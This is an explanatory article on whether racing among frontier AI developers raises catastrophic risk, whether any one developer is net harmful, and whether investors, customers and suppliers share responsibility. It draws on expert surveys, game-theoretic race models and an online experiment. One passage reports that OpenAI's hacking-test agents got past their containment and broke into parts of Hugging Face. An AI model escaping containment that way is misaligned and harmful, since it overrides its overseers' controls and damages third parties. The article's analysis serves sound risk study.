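# Are frontier AI developers net harmful because they race, and are their outside supporters responsible?

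## What is the dispute about?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, which can write, program, do research and carry out long tasks on a computer with little direction. Only a few companies do this, and they compete hard. Critics argue that the competition makes a catastrophe more likely and that each company in it does more harm than good, even if its founders set out to be careful. Some critics also blame the customers, investors, suppliers and scientists who keep the companies going. Defenders reply that powerful AI would arrive even without any one of these companies, that a careful company among the leaders lowers the danger, and that most outsiders would change nothing by withdrawing their support.

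Six developers come up most often in the dispute. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Anthropic, which Dario Amodei and six other former OpenAI researchers founded in 2021, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, makes Gemini. Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok. Meta, which owns Facebook, makes the Muse models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes its models so that anyone can download and alter them.

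Arguments about frontier AI developers tend to conflate three claims: that racing raises catastrophic risk, that a particular developer is net harmful, and that the developer's supporters share responsibility for the harm. (A race here is competition in which each developer gains by moving faster than its rivals.) The first claim doesn't imply the second, and the second doesn't imply the third. If several taxi firms in a town answer the same calls and the first car to arrive gets the fare, drivers speed and crashes go up. But the town may still have fewer crashes with one of those firms than without it, if that firm drives slowly enough and wins enough passengers from the others. And if a firm does make the roads more dangerous, the mechanic who services its brakes or the woman who calls it to get to hospital may bear no blame.

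### What "net harmful" means

A developer, or an act, is net harmful if it leaves expected outcomes worse than they would have been without it. What would have happened without it is called the counterfactual. Suppose a town would have ten car crashes a year if a new taxi firm never opened. If there are nine with the firm operating, it has left the town better off by one crash a year, even though its own cars cause three of the nine. But if its drivers cause no crashes and the older firms speed up to protect their fares, raising the total to twelve, the new firm is net harmful. Much of the dispute over safety-focused developers is about which of these two cases the AI industry resembles.

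Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same anyway. If a rival with identical habits was waiting for the newcomer's licence, the town gets its twelve crashes either way, and the newcomer's decision to open adds none. Usually the substitute would have come a little later, or been smaller or more reckless, so replaceability is rarely all or nothing. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, Musk has given roughly this reason for building AI himself, that he believes the race would go on without him. Every developer can make the same argument, and it could be true of each one individually even if the industry as a whole makes the world more dangerous.

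Harm, risk and wrongdoing are also distinct. A driver who runs a red light at an empty crossing imposes a risk but harms nobody. A careful driver who hits a child running out from behind a van causes harm but may have done nothing wrong. An ambulance driver who speeds puts people at risk, usually with good reason. No frontier developer has yet caused a catastrophe, so the charge against them concerns risk, and "net harmful" has to mean harmful in expectation. Whether a developer acts wrongly is a separate question, because a company could lower the total danger and still wrong the people it endangers, for instance by exposing them to risks they never agreed to.

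### What developers need, and who supplies it

Training a frontier model takes compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house and power them. Nvidia designs most of the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google build data centres and rent out the capacity. Some of these suppliers also compete with their customers. Google has invested in Anthropic and sells it computing power, but it also owns Google DeepMind, a rival developer.

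Developers' other needs are customers, capital and researchers, which Business Standard lists as the things they compete for. Universities train the researchers and engineers. Scientists employed elsewhere also contribute, since any developer can freely use a published method for making models more reliable. Capital came first from private investors and, in the case of OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit, from donors. Large technology companies followed, and ordinary shareholders have now joined them. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 at a valuation that *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC* (Wilcox, 2026) puts at roughly $1.5 trillion. A saver with a broad index fund already owns small stakes in Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, probably without having thought about it. The customers are individuals with monthly subscriptions, businesses that pay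 by use, and governments. Their payments cover running costs and help persuade investors that the next, larger model will pay for itself.

These contributions differ greatly in size and in how easily a developer could replace them. A leading chip designer and a monthly subscriber both "support" OpenAI, but it would be strange to judge them by the same standard without looking at what difference each one's support makes.

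### Which catastrophes, and how likely

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts the dangers of AI by cause. Misuse means that people use AI to do harm, for example by designing a pathogen or attacking a power grid. Misalignment means that a system pursues goals its makers did not intend; at the extreme, people lose control of it and can no longer correct it or switch it off. Systemic risks, such as the concentration of power in a few hands, can build up without any single system misbehaving. Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population and existential when humanity could never recover. The charge against racing developers mostly concerns loss of control and biological or cyber misuse. Experts' worries are more scattered. When participants in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts,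 picked the three areas that worried them most, only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, and 23.5% chose power centralisation, the next most common.

Estimates of probability diverge far more. AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers in December 2024 for the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, as Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026); a year earlier the median had been 5%. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents answered 1% or less and another quarter 25% or more. Only about a tenth of the people invited replied, and AI Impacts thinks the survey probably under-represents researchers at the frontier companies.

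The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel in May and June 2026 and got lower estimates on a narrower question, the chance of an AI-related catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert puts this chance at 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. Some insiders give much higher estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, wrote that there is about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone (Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*).

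These people are not all answering the same question. The AI Impacts wording counts a permanent loss of human power even if nobody dies, while the institute's wording counts only deaths. The forecasts also assume different conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. Some of the institute's lower forecasts assume that smaller disasters would push governments into protective rules before the worst happened, so they give little reason to think such rules are unnecessary.

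The gap between 2% and 10% is some evidence that racing is dangerous. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. But the two scenarios also differ in what AI can do by 2030. It is a capable assistant in the slow scenario and matches or surpasses the best humans in the rapid one. So the fivefold difference combines the effects of speed and capability, and nobody asked the forecasters to separate them.

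### Who takes which side

One camp wants frontier development stopped. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. He told Scripps News that the most likely outcome is the death of literally everyone (*How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*). The treaty proposal, which also belongs to this camp, describes the companies as stuck in a collective action problem in which each would be safer if all stopped, but none can make that happen alone. It concludes that halting the race would take every relevant company and government.

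Amodei defends careful participation. As Dubach sets out in *Two Anthropics*, Amodei argues that powerful AI will come whether or not safety-minded companies are at the front, so they should be there, and that competition on safety will then lead rivals to raise their standards in a "race to the top". Yet he has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10–25%. He and Soares disagree less about whether the danger is serious than about what happens if one worried company stays out. Their remedies have also moved closer, since Amodei and several rivals called for industry-wide limits in the autumn of 2026. More than half of the researchers in a survey described in Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

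The remaining camp doubts that AI poses a catastrophic risk, and the rest of the dispute depends on whether it is right. If AI cannot cause a catastrophe, racing cannot make one more likely. Catastrophic risk would then give no reason to call any developer net harmful, and there would be no catastrophic harm for which outside supporters could be responsible.

Sceptics argue that software would have to carry a long chain of events through the physical world to kill people on a vast scale, and that nobody has shown how it could. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that making a working pathogen depends on sequence, temperature, ordering and environment, and that one misplaced step ruins the result. If a good design were enough, he argued, drug development would be easy. Heidy Khlaaf, who once worked on safety at OpenAI and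 is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that predictions of doom cannot be proved or disproved. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI − not on AGI and Longtermist Abstractions*, Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates the effects of automated systems, point out that a coin's odds come from repeated tosses, whereas the percentages given for doom come from polling people about something without precedent. They take long-term risks seriously, but argue that this invented precision draws attention away from harms that people suffer now.

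This argument is a good reason to distrust any particular number, but a weaker reason to think the number is close to zero. Xing's obstacles are greatest for an AI that must do its own laboratory work. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, answers that an AI might trick a person into doing it. In deliberate misuse, the person is already willing to do the work. Cyberattacks need no laboratory, and at least one step towards a catastrophic attack has been observed. In July 2026, according to Business Standard, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got past their containment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products, and breaking into a company is very far from causing mass death. Still, the stakes are so high that a sceptic has to argue that the probability is tiny.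 A 1% chance of an event that kills a tenth of the world's 8.3 billion people comes to 8.3 million expected deaths among people alive today, without counting the endless future generations that Müller and Spielkamp object to including.

Some sceptics suspect that AI companies warn of danger to serve their own interests. David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot (Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026)). Astral Codex Ten's *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* replies that researchers with no company ties are just as worried, and that the company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. This seems enough to rule out the idea that the fear is a sales pitch. It doesn't answer Sacks's narrower point, because a sincere warning can still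 lead to a rule that happens to benefit whoever wrote it.

People who doubt that AI will cause human extinction can still oppose the companies. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus does not worry much about extinction because he thinks humans are too widely dispersed and too resilient. In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), he calls for a public boycott, arguing that the developers are already doing harm and, by their own admission, taking dangerous and irreversible steps without the public's consent.

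## Why would competition make developers take more risk?

The people who run a frontier developer would suffer in a catastrophe along with everyone else, so it isn't obvious why they would accept a higher chance of one to get ahead. Economists and game theorists have built small mathematical models of this problem. Each developer in the models does what is best for itself given what its rivals do, and even without foolishness or malice, the developers together run risks that a developer with no rivals would avoid. The modellers had to pick most of the numbers themselves, so the models can't measure how dangerous the real industry is, but they do show what has to be true before competition becomes dangerous.

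### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' safety levels don't affect this probability.

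A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real position in 2013, when AI groups knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so the cut brings a gain of εse/μ. The cost is that the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, where n is the number of teams, and in those cases it has made its own AI more dangerous by ε. That costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

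s = μ/(en)

as long as μ is smaller than en. If μ is larger, every team chooses total safety. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

Suppose two teams compete, with μ = 1 and e = 1. If both start at total safety, a level of 1, each wins half the time, there is no risk of disaster, and each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team then lowers its safety to 0.9, it wins 59.5% of the time and its expected payoff rises to about 0.54. The other team would do worse by staying at 1, so it cuts too, and they keep undercutting each other until both reach 0.5. A further cut to 0.4 would again win 59.5% of the time, but the extra danger would lower the payoff from 0.25 to about 0.24, so neither team makes it. The race has raised the chance of disaster from zero to 50% and halved each team's expected payoff.

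The result depends on the numbers chosen. If enmity is 0.5 instead of 1, the same two teams choose total safety. They also do if μ is 2, because ability then matters more and skimping on precautions matters less. With four teams and the original numbers, safety falls to 0.25 and the probability of disaster rises to 75%, because a team's carelessness harms it only when it wins, and each team now wins a quarter of the time instead of half.

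More surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous. If neither of the two teams knows its own or its rival's capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5, and the probability of disaster is a half. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability. The most capable team possible still chooses 0.5, but weaker teams choose less safety to stay competitive, and the probability of disaster rises to two thirds. If everyone's capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is limited to its lead over the second team. That lead averages a third, so the probability of disaster is again two thirds. Today's developers publish test scores for their models, which puts them closer to the public case than to the case where no capabilities are known.

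Adding teams always increases the danger when no team's capability is known, or when every team's capability is known to all. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, provided that capability matters enough to winning. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many competitors.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

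*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or surpasses people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into safety lowers the chance of what the paper calls doom, but it slows the firm down and so makes it less likely to build AGI first.

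If a fixed pool of chips, money and researchers is split among more firms, more of the total goes to speed and less to safety, and AGI becomes more likely to end in doom when it arrives. Intuitively, a firm that owns the whole pool has no rivals, so moving faster only brings its reward forward. A firm with rivals can also take the reward from them by moving faster. A small firm has a lot to gain from this because most of the reward would otherwise be likely to go to its rivals.

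Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that as the number of firms grows, the danger can rise so far that, above a critical market size, achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner. The firms keep racing anyway, because staying out can be worse. As an invented example, suppose that safe AGI is worth 10 to the winner and nothing to the losers, that doom is worth −100 to every firm whoever causes it, and that the chance of doom is 20%. The winner's expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100, or −12. But a firm that stays out while a rival races faces the same chance of doom with no chance of the prize, so its expected value is −20. It would prefer that nobody raced, but if a rival is going to race, it does better by joining in.

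This is a mathematical version of Musk's reason for building AI. It also bears on Sacks's charge of regulatory capture. In an account of the research published by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the authors work, Bueno de Mesquita says that firms may support common constraints because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. A leader who favours regulation could therefore be both selfish and sincerely frightened.

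Limiting the firms' resources doesn't always reduce the risk. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but they raise the chance of doom only when the number of firms is above the critical size. When there are fewer firms, extra resources can make AGI safer, because each firm can spend more on safety without falling behind. A cap on chips could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

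A government could also enter the race with its own project that puts safety ahead of speed. If the project wins, AGI arrives more safely, and private firms can be more cautious when one of their rivals isn't rushing. The paper finds that cautious public entry improves welfare only in some environments. Even a cautious project adds a competitor, and one that rushed would have the same effect as another private firm. The benefit therefore seems to depend on whether rivals believe the government will stay cautious even when it looks like losing.

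*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, reaches a different conclusion about the number of players. In its model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but if even one player crosses an unknown threshold, the technology destroys everyone. So a player who is stricter than the loosest rival gives up strength without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all the players choose the same level of restriction, and the player who values winning most determines how safe that level can be.

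In this model, two players take more risk than one, but adding a third or fourth can make all of them more careful, because with more players, slightly relaxing safety is less likely to decide who wins. By Polborn's formula, having two players is the worst case whenever the most eager player would lose more from a catastrophe than it would gain from winning.

The two models give different results because their assumptions about safety differ. In the 2025 model, restraint uses no resources, which fits decisions about what a finished AI system may do without human approval. In the 2026 model, safety uses chips and staff that could otherwise speed up development, which fits research and testing. Developers have to make both kinds of choice, so neither model's result about the number of competitors is safe to apply to the whole industry.

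### How fast would developers go under a common rule?

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to estimate the size of racing's effect. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer decides what share of its compute to use to make its models more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest goes to serving customers.

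Safety research accumulates month by month and makes every later model less dangerous. A slower developer therefore knows more about how to handle each level of capability when it reaches it, but it also runs dangerous systems for longer at each level. In Gan's main calculation, the benefit of the added knowledge outweighs the harm of the longer exposure, so delay reduces the total danger.

The model measures danger as a hazard, the rate at which a catastrophe occurs given that none has happened yet. Hazards add up over time, so a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives a probability of catastrophe of about 11%. For each developer, one more month of delay is worth accepting only if it removes enough total hazard. Gan calls the amount required the hurdle.

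A common rule could set one pace for every developer, chosen to maximise their combined payoff. They would all arrive together, so none would lose the lead by waiting. The only drawback of waiting another month would be that everyone's reward came a month later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, that delay reduces the reward's value by 0.25%, so the developers would accept it if it removed at least 0.25% of hazard.

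A racing developer also considers only its own losses, a problem called the hazard externality. A catastrophe caused by any one of three developers would destroy the value of all three, but each counts only its own third. Each therefore ignores two thirds of the benefit of its own caution, so that benefit must be three times as large before waiting seems worthwhile, and the hurdle rises from 0.25% to 0.75%.

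Developers also compete for a prize, commercial leadership at the end of the takeoff, which makes up half of the industry's final value in the model. A month's head start improves a developer's odds against each rival by about 8%, and a year's head start multiplies them by 2.5. A developer one year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level. Losing a month to its rivals therefore lowers a developer's expected payoff by 2.5%. Because the developer counts only a third of the hazard, the reduction in hazard has to be three times as large to make up for this loss, which adds 7.5%.

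In symbols, a developer stops speeding up when

V = Nr + κ(N−1)π

where V is the hazard that one more month of delay would remove, N the number of developers, r the monthly discount rate, κ the strength of a head start, and π the prize's share of the industry's final value. With three developers this comes to 0.25% for discounting, 0.50% for the hazard externality and 7.5% for the contest, or about 8.3% a month. That is 33 times the hurdle under a common rule.

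Three racing developers get through the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months, and the probability falls to 6%.

| | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
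| Four developers racing | 95% (the maximum) | 14.6 months | 81% |

The 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group mentioned earlier. The 75% is that group's judgement about a takeoff at full speed, and Gan tuned the model to reproduce it. Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, and set the strength of a head start so that they would choose to do so. The model therefore gives no evidence that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, or that real developers race this hard. It shows that if full speed were that dangerous and developers went that fast anyway, impatience and disregard for one another's losses would explain only 0.75 of the 8.3 percentage points. Gan attributes the rest to the prize because nothing else in the model could explain it.

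The common rule is also extreme. Spending 0.06% of compute on capability research for almost six years is close to a standstill, and governments and shareholders seem unlikely to accept it. If the rule can delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, the probability of catastrophe falls only to 47%. One developer slowing down alone achieves much less than all developers following the same limit.

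Gan also reruns the model with a 25% probability of catastrophe at full speed. The racing hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, still 6.9 times the hurdle under a common rule. A common rule lowers the probability of catastrophe to 3.8%, so racing remains much more dangerous than going slowly together, though the gap shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21.

The main cause of the gap depends on the level of danger. In the 75% case, removing the prize alone closes 91% of the gap. But if developers first start counting all the harm their own speed does, removing the prize closes only another 39%. A developer that ignores others' losses puts too much weight on every private gain from speed, including the prize, so removing either cause weakens the other. Averaged over the two orders, the prize accounts for 65% of the gap in the 75% case and 44% in the 25% case, where disregard for others' losses is the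 larger cause. If the full-speed probability is below about 11.8%, developers would devote more than half their compute to capability research even without a prize.

The numbers in the table also depend on an assumption about hazard. Gan assumes that the industry's total hazard at a given pace stays the same however many developers there are, so with each new entrant, every developer accounts for a smaller share of it and worries less about it. It seems at least as natural to assume that each new developer adds its own hazard. On that assumption, the hurdle peaks at three developers, and a fourth lowers it from about 8.3% to 8.0% a month, so each developer races slightly less hard. Total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculates because there are more dangerous projects, so an extra competitor can make the world less safe without making any existing developer more reckless.

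### Does the first to arrive win a prize?

In all these models, the winner gets something that the others don't, and the strength of that reward greatly affects how much risk developers take. If a head start counts for half as much in Gan's model, three developers take about 29 months and the probability of catastrophe is 49%. If it counts for twice as much, they race at the maximum pace and the probability is 81%. In Polborn's model, once a slight technical edge will almost certainly decide the contest, players drop every restriction even if they value winning far less than they fear a catastrophe.

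AI may not offer a prize of this kind. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three worked at OpenAI, gives reasons on both sides. The first company to develop a technology can patent it or keep it secret, make it hard for customers to leave, and secure scarce hardware, data and researchers. But a latecomer can use the leader's research without paying for it, see what customers want, and wait until regulations are clearer. Askell and colleagues cite work suggesting that the advantages of coming late often outweigh those of coming first, and they present their own analysis as a look at the more pessimistic scenarios.

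They also point out that the race may have no finish line, and that developers may keep trying to stay ahead of one another, as firms do in many industries. Developers would still have a reason to hurry, particularly when the gap between them is small. A developer with a long lead has less reason to trade safety for speed, as in the two-team model when capabilities are public.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether the winner could gain the most extreme prize, complete dominance over the losers. The paper is mainly about powerful countries and argues that racing isn't in their own interest, partly because it makes their opponents more likely to race. If losing is survivable, there is much less reason to cut corners to avoid it.

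However, the models depend on what developers believe about the prize, and a company can race for a prize that doesn't exist. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a study of liability insurance for frontier AI, argues that we should assume developers believe the winner will decide the fate of humanity. If so, doubts about the prize are less reassuring, at least until developers share them.

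Companies could also agree that whoever wins will give part of the profits to good causes. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such an agreement to the two-team model. Suppose the winner gives away half, and firms value donated money half as much as money they keep. Using the earlier numbers, winning is now worth 0.75, and losing to a successful rival is worth 0.25 instead of nothing. The effective enmity falls from 1 to two thirds, both teams raise their safety level from 0.5 to 0.75, and the probability of disaster falls from 50% to 25%. The firms have to trust that the winner will pay, and it might be hard to take a company to court after it has built the most powerful technology in the world.

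In Gan's model, developers also gain nothing from speed if they all publish their capability findings immediately. Nobody can get ahead, so they all slow to the pace set by the common rule. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals. Publication also has to leave developers no private way of going faster. In the two-team model, teams that know they are evenly matched cut their precautions almost to nothing, because skimping on safety is the only way left to pull ahead.

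### Does it matter that a disaster would strike everyone?

Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, argues that a bigger potential catastrophe need not make developers more careful, because ruin that falls on every player alike cancels out of each one's calculation. In the invented example above, a firm that joins a rival in the race and wins half the time can expect −16, against −20 if it stays out. If the loss from doom is 1,000 instead of 100, the figures become −196 and −200, so joining is better by 4 in both cases.

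The cancellation is exact only if the firm's own participation leaves the total danger unchanged. If its speed adds to the danger, a worse catastrophe gives it a reason to hold back. This restrains developers in Gan's model, and Gan reports that in a related 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, a high enough risk rules out racing indefinitely. A developer's restraint therefore depends heavily on whether its leaders think they are adding to the danger or think it would be just as great without them.

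Many disasters wouldn't affect everyone equally. Bova and colleagues note that the two-team model gives all firms the same payoff after a disaster, as might happen if it led to a complete ban on the technology. But a cyberattack that disabled hospitals could leave the developer whose model made it possible in business. That developer would then take even less of the harm into account than in these models. Gan's common rule also leaves out other people's losses, because it maximises only the developers' combined payoff. Counting those losses would favour going even slower, although people waiting for better medicines would lose something from the delay.

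Tan proposes making developers privately liable for enough of the damage that waiting becomes worthwhile again. This might work for disasters after which the courts still function and the company can pay. It would do little to deter developers from risking human extinction, because no one would survive to bring a claim.

### Does safety have to cost speed?

Safety takes time and money. Askell and colleagues mention the work of choosing data carefully, testing systems, studying their effects on society and sometimes doing new research to make sure a system is reliable. A cautious company may also have to delay a release, accept worse performance (by limiting a self-driving car's speed, for example) or give up a profitable product.

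But making a product safer can also make it better. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* observes that spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on quality. A business that asks an AI system to tidy its customer records doesn't want the system to delete them, so models that follow instructions reliably are easier to sell. In the two-team model, any precaution lowers a team's score. If some precautions raise it instead, competition will push developers to adopt those.

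Askell and colleagues use the economics of product safety to identify several ways a company can profit from being careful. Customers who can tell which products are dangerous will avoid them or pay less for them. Accidents damage a company's reputation and lose it some future sales. Injured people can sue, and a series of accidents may bring burdensome regulation on the whole industry. A company that expects to deal with the same customers and officials for many years should take these costs into account even if it cares only about profit. Employees and managers usually care about other things as well, and Askell and colleagues expect those motives to favour safety more often than not.

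Market incentives for safety work less well for AI than for most products. Buyers can't inspect an AI system any more than passengers can inspect the software that flies an aeroplane, and even experts struggle to explain why a neural network behaves as it does. Customers can't pay extra for safety they have no way of recognising. They also don't bear all the consequences of an unsafe product. A car with faulty brakes, for example, endangers pedestrians who had no say in buying it. Microsoft asked for regulation of facial recognition for a related reason. People can use the technology to invade privacy or suppress political speech, and without liability or regulation, a company may find that safeguards cost more than they bring in.

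Liability and regulation can correct these failures, and no developer falls behind by obeying a rule that binds them all. But a rule that only covers safety spending doesn't stop the race. In Gan's model, when every developer has to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, they race harder, which offsets part of the benefit, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. If a common rule also controlled the pace, the same spending would lower the probability to 4%.

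Slowing down helps only if people learn something from the extra time. If safety research in Gan's model produces no knowledge, each extra month is just another month of running dangerous systems, and even a common rule wouldn't slow anyone down. So a critic of racing has to believe that safety research works, at least given time.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* expects fierce competition to lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident. But it argues that the same companies neglect research on unlikely but extremely large catastrophes, because competing for market share forces them to think short term. A company whose model keeps inventing legal cases will lose customers within weeks, and it can fix the fault and win some of them back. A company gets no warning from lost sales before a catastrophe, and there may be no customers to win back afterwards.

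## Have competing developers cut safety in practice?

The race models show why a developer might cut safety to stay ahead, but not that any developer has. Evidence about actual behaviour comes from an online experiment, a survey of experts and, above all, the companies' record. The effect of competition is hard to isolate in all of this evidence, because developers can also be careless, impatient or short of money for reasons unrelated to competition.

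### An experiment on racing

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up people recruited online and had each pair play companies competing to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe move took a player forward one step, while an Unsafe move took them forward one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each round, so players didn't know when it would end. The player who had gone further won 100 units of the game's currency, and players who tied split the prize.

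Unsafe moves were risky only for the player who made them. A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all their earnings from the game. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, someone in the 60% group who won after six Unsafe moves in nine rounds would have a 40% chance of losing everything.

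These rules give players a strong incentive to take a small risk. A player whose rival always plays Safe can win outright by playing Unsafe just once in nine rounds. Even in the 90% group, that move brings only a 10% chance of a setback, so it raises the player's expected prize from 50 units to 90.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions in advance, which stops researchers from claiming afterwards that they expected whatever they found. They predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, would predict how they played. But players chose Unsafe about equally often at both risk levels, and their attitude to risk made no significant difference.

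The paper's positive findings come from a later search through 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest pattern is that players tended to respond to a rival's Unsafe move by playing Unsafe themselves. When the race was tied and a player had just played Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe.

The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker, even though the paper takes its title from this effect. In the full analysis, the effect is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) if the calculation accounts for each player's opening move, and not significant (p = 0.113) otherwise. It also depends on the player's last move. Among players who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to play Unsafe again.

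People playing a short game online have no shareholders, regulators or long-term reputation to consider. They can also see every move their rival makes, while developers often can't see how carefully a rival tests its models. So we can't infer from the experiment how often companies cut corners. But it does make it more believable that people who aren't especially fond of risk may still match a rival's recklessness, which is one part of the argument about racing.

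Even within the game, it is unclear whether competition made the players less safe, because every participant had a rival and Fernández Domingos and Han varied only the size of the risk. Unsafe moves also earned more in the short term, so someone playing alone might have chosen them too. A better test would include people with no rival. It would also make a setback hurt both players, since shared disaster is central to most of the race models but absent from this game.

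### What do experts think?

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study of 272 experts mentioned earlier, used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

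They rated "competitive dynamics", meaning developers or states rushing out AI systems to gain an advantage, at 3.49 out of 5 for severity, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of a list of 24 risks. On average, they gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%). That fell to about 7% if companies and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk, one of the largest falls among the 24 risks.

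A catastrophe here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or severe damage to something like democracy. This is a much lower bar than the death of a tenth of humanity, so the 16.6% isn't comparable to the forecasts of extinction or mass death. The experts also chose which risks to rate based on their expertise, and people who study AI races probably worry about them more than most.

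More importantly, the definition that the experts read already included the claim that racing increases the risk of unsafe releases. Their answers show how bad they expect the consequences to be, but can't confirm that racing has this effect. To find out whether it does, we need to look at what companies have done.

### Did rivals push Google and OpenAI into emergencies?

Google's management declared a "code red" in December 2022, a few weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The following month, The New York Times reported that Google planned to speed up its ethical reviews of AI products and to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept when releasing them. If the report is right, this is unusually direct evidence that a rival's release affected a company's tolerance for risk. However, the risks were mostly that a chatbot would give false or offensive answers, and the plan doesn't show how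 much more risk Google took.

OpenAI declared its own code red three years later, in December 2025, shortly after Google released Gemini 3. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. Jacobs reports in *Sam Altman orders "code red" for ChatGPT* that code red is the company's highest level of urgency, above yellow and orange, and that Altman encouraged staff to transfer temporarily to the effort. Altman also said that a new model was due the following week and had beaten Gemini in OpenAI's own tests.

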